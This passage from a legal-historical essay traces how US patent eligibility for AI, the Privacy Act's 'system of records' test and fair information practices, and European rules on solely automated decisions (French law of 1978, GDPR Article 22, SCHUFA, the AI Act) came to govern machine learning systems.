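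On September 26, 2025, a panel that included the Office's new director, John Squires, reversed the board. It agreed that the claims recited a mathematical concept, but found that they improved how the model itself works by saving storage and reducing complexity. The applicant still did not get its patent because, as Fish & Richardson's *Director Squires Issues Section 101-Focused Appeals Review Panel Decision* points out, the panel left in place a rejection for obviousness. Squires's panel wanted examiners to rely mainly on novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure, which examiners in the 1960s had lacked the means to assess for software.

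The Office made *Desjardins* precedential on November 4. According to Dinsmore's *New USPTO Director Immediately Wades into the 101 Subject Matter Eligibility Mess*, it was the board's second precedential decision on eligibility, after one in 2013, and examiners must follow it. That made it harder for them to disregard than a memo. In December, Kim (2025) added *Desjardins* to the examination manual in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* and warned against dismissing parts of a claim as generic computer components without considering whether they improve the technology.

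Squires also issued two memos that month on declarations, in which applicants submit evidence that an invention is eligible. *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026) reports that he updated the advice on April 30, 2026. The board has since followed *Desjardins* in reversing an examiner's refusal of claims on a business method. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* notes that the board found the technical advantage stated in the application sufficient.

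Federal judges have not followed. In *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, decided on July 7, 2026, the Federal Circuit struck down two patents on using neural networks to assess photographs of patients' teeth and orthodontic aligners. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labeled images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the judges treated this as ordinary machine learning, and that the case for the patents was weaker because they listed suitable off-the-shelf networks. The software made an assessment orthodontists already made, and doing it faster was not enough to make it patentable. The decision is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it.

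Esfandiari (2026) reports in *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible* that in September the Federal Circuit ruled against patent claims on calculating profitability that a trial judge had found eligible. Brachmann (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* that on November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach.

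*Desjardins* and *Recentive* are compatible on their facts, since the applicant in *Desjardins* changed how a model learns, while Recentive used existing methods on new data. Harder cases fall between them. In one of the Office's examples, a claim on blocking malicious traffic is eligible because it improves network security, though it doesn't improve the neural network itself. A defendant could cite *Recentive* against such a claim, and the owner could respond with *SRI v. Cisco* (2019), where the Federal Circuit upheld claims on detecting suspicious network activity. Still, an applicant who relies on the Office's examples may get a patent that fails in court. In the late 1960s, by contrast, the Office refused claims that its appeals court would have allowed.

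### Who counts as an inventor

Stephen Thaler, whose copyright claim failed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, had already lost a similar argument about patents. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual," which ordinarily means a human being. The holding did not depend on any older agency manual.

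The case left open how much a person must contribute when using AI. In February 2024 the Office answered with guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claim. Examiners were to judge this with a test that courts had developed for joint human inventors. Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Issues Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility* distinguishes this guidance from the question of eligibility.

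The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, after 21 months. It reasoned that the joint-inventor test does not fit one person working with AI, because the AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, not a second inventor. Examiners now ask the traditional question, whether the person conceived the invention. Treating AI as a tool is close to CONTU's view of the computer as an "inert instrument". The Copyright Office, by contrast, counts what the machine contributes against the applicant. The patent guidance was easy to reverse because no court or legislature had adopted it and there had been little time for practice to form around it.

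### Where the present category came from

The 1968 guidelines probably had little effect on their own. They lasted a year, and examiners refused program claims before and after. The Office had more influence as a litigant. It kept making the pencil-and-paper argument after the appeals court had rejected it, and the claim it then took to the Supreme Court really could be worked with pencil and paper. If the first case there had been about Prater and Wei's machine, the justices might have written a narrower opinion, or one that didn't mention mental processes.

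Nearly everything else came from the courts, which were already refusing claims under the mental steps doctrine in the 1940s. *Benson* gave the doctrine the Supreme Court's authority, and *CyberSource* revived the pen-and-paper test eight years before the Office made "mental processes" a heading. Some limit on software patents would very likely exist even without the Office. The rule against patenting formulas is older than electronic computers, and the Court's objections to patents on financial practices in *Bilski* and *Alice* did not depend on whether anyone could do the arithmetic by hand. The Office's distinct contribution was therefore to ask whether a person could perform a machine's steps. It took that question from cases about human work and applied it to computers when it lacked the staff and files to examine them properly.

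That question remains after the shortage because it is now part of case law, which new guidance cannot repeal. Congress could change the law, and a pending bill, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, would abolish the abstract idea exception, according to World IP Review. Until Congress or the Supreme Court acts, the Office can tell its examiners to apply the category narrowly, but courts can still invalidate the patents they grant under the courts' broader version.

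## The record in US privacy law: systems of records and fair information practices

The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally lets people see and correct information a federal agency holds about them, but only if it is in a system of records, meaning records the agency retrieves by a person's name or identifier. This test suited paper files and simple databases, but it works less well for a model that infers things about people from patterns in data. Congress wrote the test into the Act, so agency guidance could only interpret it. The Act also drew on the work of an advisory committee, whose five principles have spread much further than the Act.

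### The 1973 committee and its computers

The committee first met in the spring of 1972, at the request of Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was its chair when it reported. Its members included the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller, two state legislators, a labor union official, and managers from hospitals, insurance and computing. According to HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), most members probably felt no urgency about the subject at first but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

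Early computerized record systems stored data on magnetic tape, disks, drums and punched cards. One of them, the National Driver Register, helped states find out whether an applicant had lost a license in another state. Because searching was easy, most states checked every applicant instead of only the suspicious ones. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut to about 500 by hand. Roughly a quarter of those were still wrong, so about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost a license.

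The committee expected no dramatic breakthroughs in computing over the next few years. But it noticed that organizations were using statistics to label people as high risk, and it warned against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each member of a group will behave as the group does on average. Its definition of personal data included facts that give a clear basis for inferring something about a person, such as attendance at a meeting.

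HEW's committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice based on five principles:

1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organization uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
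5. An organization must make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

The code would have covered automated systems in government and business. Violators would have faced criminal penalties and lawsuits, including class actions. The committee did not want a federal agency to license these systems, because it thought licensing would be complicated and costly and might block useful applications.

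It proposed separate rules for administrative and statistical systems. An administrative system holds data used to make decisions about particular people, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. A statistical system holds data only for research or reporting. People would have had a right to see and correct their administrative records, but the rules for purely statistical systems focused on confidentiality and independent checking. This made sense when a survey produced a table of averages, but an agency can now use research data to build a model and apply it to individuals, who may include the people in the original data.

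### How Congress and the budget office narrowed the code

Congress applied the Privacy Act only to federal agencies and some of their contractors. The Senate's draft had included a permanent commission that could judge whether a proposed record system met the Act's privacy standards. The final compromise left the review of new systems to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. It also created a temporary commission to study the Act and the private sector.

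The Act required OMB to write guidelines, which it issued in July 1975, less than three months before most of the law took effect. The 1973 committee had wanted any federal requirement that others collect personal data to be set by a regulation adopted after public comment, not by "program guidelines or manuals". OMB said it was not issuing its guidelines under the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking section, but invited comments anyway.

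OMB's *Privacy Act Implementation* (1975) translated the statute into specific tasks for agencies. An agency had to publish a notice describing each system of records, tell people why it was asking for information, let them see their records and request changes, and keep an account of most disclosures outside the agency. It could keep only information that was relevant and necessary to a function authorized by law or executive order, and it faced special limits on recording people's political or religious activities.

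A single fact about a person counted as a "record" if it came with a name, number or other identifier, such as a fingerprint. But most of the duties applied only if the record belonged to a system of records. In OMB's reading, a group of records qualified only if the agency could retrieve them by personal identifier and did so in practice. OMB gave the example of an agency that keeps files on the companies it regulates. The files may contain personal information about company officers, but they are not a system of records if staff look them up only by company.

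Suppose a benefits agency has a file on a claimant called Maria Lopez, and staff find it by typing her name. That file is in a system of records, so Lopez can read it and ask for corrections unless the agency has claimed an exemption. Analysts at the same agency then load millions of old claims, organized by date and office, into a model that looks for signs of fraud. The model infers that people with Lopez's combination of age, address and work history often misreport their income. If nobody retrieves records from the collection of old claims by name or identifying number, the collection is probably not a system of records, even though Lopez's name appears in it.

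Lopez regains some rights if the agency puts a fraud score in her own file, because the score is then information about her in a system the Act covers. She could see and dispute the score, but it is much less clear that she could see the data behind it.

Officials recognized this problem almost at once. In 1977 the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission, with Ware as vice chairman, published its assessment, *The Privacy Act of 1974*, which concluded that the definition "springs from a manual rather than a computer-based model of information processing". A computer could find people by their characteristics without anyone entering a name. The Veterans Administration had already used this method to list names for another agency, searching by psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes. Programs could also search the full text of letters and reports.

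Agencies had reported 6,723 systems of records by the end of 1975. Of these, 73% were entirely manual, but the other 27% held more than 81% of the individual records. The retrieval test therefore fit most of the systems, but computers already held most of the data. These figures leave out collections that agencies had excluded because they did not search them by name.

### *Henke*: is the ability to search by name enough?

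Wanda Henke was president and co-owner of a company that developed earthquake engineering technology. Between 1990 and 1992 the company applied three times for grants from a Commerce Department program, and the program rejected every application. Staff summarized the reviewers' comments for Henke but would not give her the reviews, so she asked for them under the Privacy Act.

The program stored its paper files by proposal number. It also had databases with about 70 fields, including one for the name of each company's contact person. Anyone who typed "Wanda Henke" into that field could get her proposal numbers in seconds and then pull the paper files. Staff said they did not use the databases that way. The trial judge ruled for Henke because they could have, and worried that people's rights would otherwise "wax or wane" with an agency's search habits.

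The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Wanda Henke v. United States Department of Commerce* (1996). Congress had defined a system of records as one from which information "is retrieved" by name. Another bill from 1974 would have covered records that "may be retrieved" that way, and a third would have covered information that was "computer-accessible or manual-accessible". The judges also worried that if the ability to search by name were enough to make something a system of records, an agency could discover years later that it had been running one without publishing a notice or claiming any of the exemptions that protect confidential material.

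The D.C. Circuit said judges should also consider what the agency does and why it collected the information. A few searches by name might be enough at the FBI, which compiles information about people to investigate them. The grant program dealt with businesses and collected contact names only for administrative convenience, so the court gave little weight to two searches that staff had made at Henke's request.

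The guidelines helped the government but probably did not decide the case, because the judges relied mainly on the statute's wording. The judges did note in a footnote that OMB's company-file example was almost identical to Henke's situation, and an earlier decision had said that the guidelines deserved deference. *Loper Bright* has since ended that kind of deference, though OMB's reading is early and consistent enough to keep some weight. A later OMB circular on the Privacy Act says it does not rescind the 1975 guidelines. OMB (2016) reissued its separate circular on agencies' reporting and publication duties.

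### Why the definition survived

The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Appendix B* offered Congress a complete revision of the Act. According to The IT Law Wiki, Congress never passed the commission's recommendations on the definition and related problems, and OMB never addressed them in later guidance. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, again suggested that lawmakers consider covering all identifiable personal information the government uses.

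This looks more like avoidable lock-in than anything in the copyright record, because officials had identified the fault and drafted an alternative within three years. Whether it was avoidable depends on how hard it would have been to switch. Agencies would have had to find and describe collections they had never organized around people, and decide how to give access to them without exposing other people's information.

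Official forecasts of the cost of privacy law deserve some suspicion. In 1974 OMB estimated that the Privacy Act would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to start. The Privacy Protection Study Commission reported that agencies spent about $29 million on starting up and $37 million on the first year of operation. A broader definition of "system of records" would have cost more, but given these figures it is hard to believe that expense alone ruled it out.

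### How the five principles spread

The principles were easier to reuse because they were not tied to the retrieval test. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted privacy guidelines with eight principles covering collection limits, data quality, purpose specification, use limits, security, openness, individual participation and accountability. Most of these match parts of the 1973 code, but the collection principle went further by calling for limits on gathering personal data in the first place, without defining those limits. According to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*, the OECD kept all eight when it updated the guidelines in 2013, and the United States never put them into one general federal law.

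The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying technology that handles identifiable information. This duty does not depend on whether an agency searches the data by name, so it can apply to a model that falls outside the Privacy Act's definition. The 1973 committee had similarly suggested that officials ask, before creating a system, what purpose the data would serve, whether they could achieve it without the data, and how long they needed to keep the data in identifiable form. An assessment requires officials to answer questions like these, but it does not give the people concerned a right to see or correct anything.

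Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the 1973 principles with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in *Fair AI Practices*, published in Communications of the ACM. Both documents set out five principles, created no new rights, and relied on others to act. Rotenberg finds the similarities striking, but the documents overlap less in content than that suggests. The *Blueprint* also covers unsafe systems, algorithmic discrimination, and access to a human who can fix problems. The 1973 principles do not directly cover the first two.

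Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, writes in *Fair Information Practices* (2025) that the principles underlie many national privacy laws and that countries have agreed on them as core elements since the late 1970s. In an earlier article, *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy* (2014), he contrasted Ware's committee with the many advisory bodies whose reports are ignored. Gellman's history is better evidence that the principles were influential than that they succeeded. In an earlier version of the history, quoted in the blog post *Fair Information Practices* (2013), he describes his analysis as mostly neutral, with little criticism.

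Some version of these principles might well have spread without the American report, because people in several countries were working on the same problem at about the same time. The committee had read reports by similar bodies in Canada, Britain and Sweden, and said that it shared the concerns of the Canadian and Swedish ones.

### Where the principles help with AI

The principles work best when an AI system relies on a stored fact about a person. If a police database lists an arrest but omits that prosecutors dropped the charge, a model that reads the database will repeat the mistake. A right to see and correct the record addresses the cause of the mistake. It does the same when a model confuses two people with the same name.

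The rule about purposes also applies to some AI uses. A person who gives medical details to get treatment could object if the agency discloses them to train a fraud model. The Privacy Act weakens this protection by allowing disclosure without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. The Privacy Protection Study Commission found in 1977 that most agencies described these uses in very general terms.

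Inferences are harder to correct than facts. If a model gives someone a 30% chance of missing loan payments and the person never misses one, the estimate was not necessarily wrong. To challenge it, they would have to show that the model is badly calibrated or ignored something important, which they cannot do from their own file alone. The 1973 committee saw part of this difficulty. It thought that people could in theory protect themselves by learning of a high-risk label and contesting it, but that "a lone individual could have considerable difficulty making his case".

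Rights over one's own record do even less to address effects on groups. A model can rate people from one neighborhood as worse risks even when every fact in every file is correct, so a resident who checks their file will find nothing to amend. Finding the problem requires comparing outcomes across many people, and the principles don't give individuals the data to do that. The committee did want organizations that published statistics from administrative records to open the data to independent analysis, which would have helped, but it did not make this one of the five principles.

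Training data are hard to classify as either administrative or statistical records. The Privacy Act defines a statistical record as one that is not used in making any decision about an identifiable person. An agency could argue that its training set qualifies because staff use the model and never consult the individual training records when they make a decision. A critic could answer that the agency uses those records indirectly every time the model affects someone. The 1975 guidelines do not settle this, since their example of a statistical use is distributing money according to census totals. Correcting a record also does not change a model already trained on the old version.

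### Did procedure displace stronger limits?

Nicole Ozer, a former director of a technology program at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, takes a much less favorable view of the 1973 report in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (2025). Ozer argues that real limits on data collection had political support in the early 1970s, but that procedures for notice, access and consent took their place.

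Ozer's main example is California, where nearly 63% of voters approved a constitutional right to privacy in November 1972. It applied to both government and business, and its supporters said it would stop them from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information". Experts also supported limits on collection. Arthur Miller, who later joined the HEW committee, said in 1968 that some sensitive data should not be collected. A group of computer workers told a Senate inquiry in 1971 that the law should restrict collection and let people have data deleted. Ozer blames the turn away from limits on the politics of the War on Drugs, on Ware, and on the influential scholar Alan Westin, who came to favor safeguards instead.

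The committee wrote in its report that its idea of privacy could not determine which data an organization should record, and it doubted that criteria for when to set up a personal data system were "feasible or warranted". Ozer found that several members had pushed for limits on collection, so the committee knew of this alternative and chose not to adopt it. Ware later said that he had tried to steer members toward solutions the real world would accept.

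It is harder to show that Congress would have passed stronger limits. Californians voted for a broad right, which is easier to support than a list of data that agencies and companies may not collect. By 1971 about a third of Americans were concerned about invasions of privacy, a substantial minority but not enough to force Congress to act. Ozer reports that the transcripts of the committee's final meetings are missing, so nobody can say with confidence why it settled on procedures. Transcripts of six other meetings are public, according to the World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Resource*.

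The HEW committee predicted that a general right to privacy would not be enough without a precise definition, because courts would struggle to apply it to records. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the California Supreme Court made privacy claims much harder to win. That fits the prediction, but Ozer attributes the ruling to the court having become more conservative after voters removed three justices in 1986.

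Ozer's argument also puts too much responsibility on the committee, whose code was considerably stronger than the law Congress enacted. The code covered businesses, required consent for new uses, and allowed punitive damages. Congress and the Ford White House dropped the private sector from the law in their 1974 compromise. The Senate's proposed commission was also dropped that year, so stronger oversight had still been politically possible after the report came out. The Privacy Act nominally limited collection by requiring that information be relevant and necessary, but many law enforcement systems could claim an exemption from that requirement.

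The committee therefore probably made it easier for lawmakers to choose procedures over limits, but the evidence does not show that it prevented a stronger law. Cate (2006) criticizes the principles more cautiously in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, finding them substantially inadequate "at least as implemented". That leaves open whether the 1973 code would have worked better if Congress had enacted all of it.

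### Pooling federal data in 2025

The HEW committee worried less about hackers than about employees with permission to use a system. It described the challenge as preventing "authorized" access for "unauthorized" purposes. It also wanted to restrict the use of Social Security numbers, because a shared number makes it easier to link records from different agencies.

This became a national dispute in 2025, when the Trump administration gave staff from its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to large databases at several agencies. Unions and other groups sued. Ozer notes that they had to rely on the Privacy Act, which she thinks was inadequate even in 1974. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records, finding that the government had probably broken the Act. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction on June 6 while the case continued.

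The Social Security Administration plainly looks people up by number, so its records met the retrieval test. The dispute there was over an exception that lets an agency share a record with its own employees who need it for their work. The 1977 commission had pointed out that agencies were defining themselves as broadly as possible so that information could move freely inside them, though it had not yet found any abuse of that flexibility.

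The retrieval test could matter more once an agency has combined the data. If analysts search the combined collection only by attributes, or use it only to train a model, the agency could argue that the new collection is not a system of records. OMB's 1975 guidelines partly address this by requiring an agency that receives records from another agency's covered system to treat them as if it had compiled them itself. That would make it harder to avoid the Act by moving records between agencies, but it barely addresses a model that an agency trains on its own files.

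## The record in European privacy law: decisions made solely by machine

The US fair information practices give people rights over the facts in their files. In 1978 French legislators went further and barred officials and companies from judging a person's behavior solely on the basis of an automated profile. European law still has a category for solely automated decisions, which courts now apply to credit scores. Legislators created the category, and regulators later had to work out what "solely" means.

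### What French officials had seen by 1975

Early in 1974 the French press attacked SAFARI, a plan to identify each person by one number across all public files. The prime minister stopped government departments from linking files without his permission. His government also set up the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), often called the Tricot commission after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot.

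The commission mostly examined large filing systems. French organizations had used computers for routine administration for about twenty years at most. The tax offices had started building a national network in 1967, and by January 1974 their identification file covered 14 million taxpayers. Local health insurance funds had put 10 million names on computers and expected to reach 30 million.

The commission looked for actual harm to people's freedoms and found little. For example, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use computerized files. The commission still recommended acting, because most safeguards would take years to have an effect.

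The commission worried about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A program can apply bad reasoning to bad data, and whoever relies on the result has an interest in presenting it as infallible. The commission did not object to automating payroll, where clear rules leave little to interpret. For judgments about people, it wanted officials to use the computer to prepare a decision but actually exercise their own judgment before making it. One of its examples was a business owner who is refused credit because of a program he knows nothing about and data he cannot check.

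The commission also discussed mathematical models, which specialists were building for urban transport, river basins and world energy supplies. The official in charge usually could not analyze such a model and could counter it only with common sense, so power could pass to its builders. The commission admitted that it had no French experience to draw on. It advised officials never to rely on a model's conclusions alone, and wanted model builders to disclose their data and reasoning. Officials who used models for decisions affecting people's freedoms would have to declare that use and answer experts' questions. These duties would have applied even if a person made the final decision.

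### The ban of 1978

The Tricot commission did not include a ban on automated decisions among the main proposals listed in its conclusion. In October 1977, Communist members of the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, warned in a bill of their own that computing alone could produce a stereotyped and false image of a person. By November 17, the ban was in the text the Sénat adopted at its first reading of the government's bill.

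Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two rules about decisions that assess human behavior:

- A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality.
- A public authority or private organization may not use such processing as the *sole* basis for its decision.

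Parliament therefore knew how to write a stricter rule but applied it only to judges. Everyone else could use a profile as long as they also relied on something else, though Parliament did not specify how much. It also left out the commission's condition that the human actually exercise judgment.

Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them. The right also covered decisions not made solely by machine, so a rejected applicant could ask for the program's reasoning even if an official had signed the refusal.

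### From the French law to the GDPR

Few other data protection laws had a comparable rule before the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The directive required member states to pass matching laws, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in May 2018, applies directly.

| | French law, 1978 | Directive, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
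| Machine's role | Sole basis (for courts, any basis) | Sole basis | Sole basis |
| Processing covered | Defines a profile or personality | Evaluates personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or conduct | Any automated processing of personal data, including profiling |
| Effect required | None, but the decision must assess behavior | Legal or significant | Legal or similarly significant |
| Form | Ban | Individual right | Individual right |
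| Exceptions | None in the article | Contract, or authorization by law | The same, plus explicit consent |
| Safeguards | Right to know and contest the data and reasoning | Measures such as a chance to state one's view | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest |

All three texts apply only to decisions based solely on a machine's output. The requirement that the decision have a significant effect dates from 1995. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, a guide for researchers, explains that the GDPR rule exists because profiling can have serious consequences for people. The EU's legislators widened the rule to cover more kinds of processing and guaranteed access to a human in most of the excepted cases, but also added an exception for consent. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based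 on Profiling*, argue that Article 22 looks stronger than Article 15 but doubt that it will have much practical effect on profiling.

French law has changed less. When Parliament adapted it to the GDPR in 2018, a committee adopted the deputy Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which kept the complete ban for court decisions and the "sole basis" test for all others. A Senate amendment to the same bill (Sénat, *Aperçu de l'amendement*, 2022) extended another part of the French rule to decisions that significantly affect a person but have no legal effects.

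The early rule therefore passes the test of copying, both within France and in the EU. Similar laws were rare before 1995, which also makes it less likely that EU legislators would have arrived at the same category without the French example. *Data Rights in Transition* (Bosua, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) still lists the category among "new and emerging rights", 47 years after the French law.

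The right to an explanation narrowed after the French law of 1978. The 1995 directive guaranteed information about a system's logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, and the GDPR kept that link. A person whose refusal involved a human therefore has a weaker claim to an explanation under the GDPR than under the French law. The Council of Europe, a separate organization with its own data protection treaty, stayed closer to the French law in a draft right to "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when the results are applied to a person.

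### How regulators read the text

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. A bank could read this as a right to object, which would let it automate every loan decision until a customer complained. If it read the article as a prohibition, it would need to qualify for one of the exceptions before it started. The choice matters because people who don't know that a machine made a decision are unlikely to object.

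The EU's national data protection authorities read the rule as a prohibition. Through an independent advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party (Groupe de travail « Article 29 »), they published draft guidelines in October 2017 and the final version, *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée*, in February 2018. They pointed to the GDPR's preamble, which lists the cases in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that such decisions are otherwise forbidden. The regulation's structure also favors this reading. Article 21 already contains a right to object, and an exception for people who have explicitly consented would do little if the rule only protected people who objected.

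The regulators also decided that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organization cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the machine's output without influencing the result. This reading is reasonable, because someone who never affects the outcome contributes nothing to the basis of the decision. It does take more interpretation than the prohibition, since a decision signed by a person is not, read literally, solely automated.

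The idea dated back to at least 1975, when the Tricot commission asked for the actual exercise of judgment. Later, but still before the guidelines, a member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, asked the government to confirm that human involvement must be real and not merely formal. The exchange concerned a 2014 study by the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. A 2016 report to the French data protection regulator, *Rapport présenté en séance plénière*, described questions about controlling algorithms as "not new" for the institution, citing articles of the 1978 law.

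### A loan officer who almost always agrees

Suppose a bank's model recommends whether to grant each loan, and an officer approves 98 of every 100 recommendations, spending less than a minute on each. The officer has the authority to overrule the model and sometimes does. Are the bank's decisions solely automated?

The rate of agreement cannot show how many of the model's mistakes the officer catches. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice, and that the officer overrules the model 20 times, so the bank reports 98% agreement. If all 20 overruled recommendations were mistaken, the officer has caught 40% of the mistakes. If the officer overruled recommendations at random, the officer has probably caught about one mistake.

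The time an officer spends on each application is more revealing. In under a minute, an officer can read a score and perhaps a summary, but can hardly consider all the relevant data in an application with bank statements and an employment history. It would also matter whether the officer can see what produced the score, and whether the bank penalizes officers who overrule it. The bank could test how closely its officers read by adding files with known mistakes to the queue.

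Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so the two overruled cases do not exempt the other 98. Under the guidelines, those 98 are probably solely automated unless the bank can show that the officer really assessed them. An applicant would have trouble proving that the officer did not, because only the bank knows how long the officer took.

### *SCHUFA*: when a score is already a decision

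The EU's Court of Justice avoided the question of how carefully the human looked. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a negative assessment of the applicant. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that its clients made the decisions.

On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the bank would have to give the applicant an explanation it did not have, and the agency that had the explanation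 would not have to provide it. The judges also agreed with the regulators that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

The ruling extends the word "decision" to a step that one company takes before another acts. This suits current systems, in which a bank may buy its scores from one firm and its fraud checks from another. But it makes the legality of a scoring agency's work depend on how heavily its clients rely on the scores, which the agency may not be able to observe. The Court also left national judges to decide how much reliance counts as strong.

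If the loan officer's scores come from an outside agency, 98% agreement is good evidence that the bank draws strongly on them. *SCHUFA* is less clearly relevant if the bank built the model itself, because the bank then has the information and there is no gap to fill. An applicant would have to rely more on the regulators' test of meaningful involvement. The law is even less certain if a language model only summarizes the application. The summary may largely determine what the officer decides, but it contains no score or recommendation that a court could call a decision.

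### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what an explanation must contain

The second case began when a mobile phone company denied an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. *France*, a summary by the law firm Rödl & Partner, says that the Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit company to explain its method, and that the company partly refused because of its trade secrets.

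Scholars had argued since 2016 about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that it does where a decision is solely automated. The company must describe, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

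In 1995, legislators wrote about the "logic involved" in automated processing, when the phrase suggested rules that someone could write down. A credit company can say that an applicant would have passed with two more years at the same address, even if its model has thousands of parameters and no readable rules. This helps the applicant, but it does not tell them whether counting years at an address is a fair way to judge them.

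The right still covers only decisions made solely by machine. Because of *SCHUFA*, many people whose applications pass through a bank employee can claim it, but someone whose application received real human review generally cannot. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit in either case.

### Reform in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would list the conditions under which an organization may make decisions solely by machine, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would remain contract, legal authorization and explicit consent. But a company could rely on the contract condition even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove the argument that automation is never "necessary" for a loan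 that bank staff could assess themselves. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

The UK kept the GDPR's wording on solely automated decisions when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most such decisions if the organization informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

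The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and requires organizations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. Parliament thus put the regulators' test into British statute, but removed the general prohibition that the same regulators had read into Article 22. If the loan officer's bank were found to review decisions only nominally, it would once have had to look for an exception to that prohibition, but under the new Act it would mainly have to provide safeguards.

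### How the AI Act treats the human

In the AI Act of 2024, EU legislators kept the idea of human involvement but made it a duty for high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, and override or stop it. The people overseeing it must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

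A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human reviews it, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight and still applies once a company provides it. The Act's right to an explanation also omits the word "solely". It covers decisions that an organization makes based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In that respect the AI Act returns to Article 3 of the French law. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for systems such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027.

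### Foresight, or a human for show?

In 1975, French officials described someone being refused credit by an unknown program, half a century before the Court of Justice heard such a case. They warned that combining harmless facts could reveal sensitive ones, and wanted the right of access to cover the results of processing as well as the original data. They also advised against detailed technical rules, because even a law's terms could become outdated within a few years. Parliament wrote the law in terms of decisions and profiles and didn't name any machine, so judges could later apply much the same idea to statistical scores.

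But organizations could often avoid the rule by having an employee review each decision, so few had reason to seek its repeal, and its long survival doesn't prove that it worked. If a loan officer costs a bank €30 an hour, a one-minute review adds 50 cents to each application. Before *SCHUFA*, such a review could be enough to defeat a claim under Article 22 unless someone proved that it was nominal.

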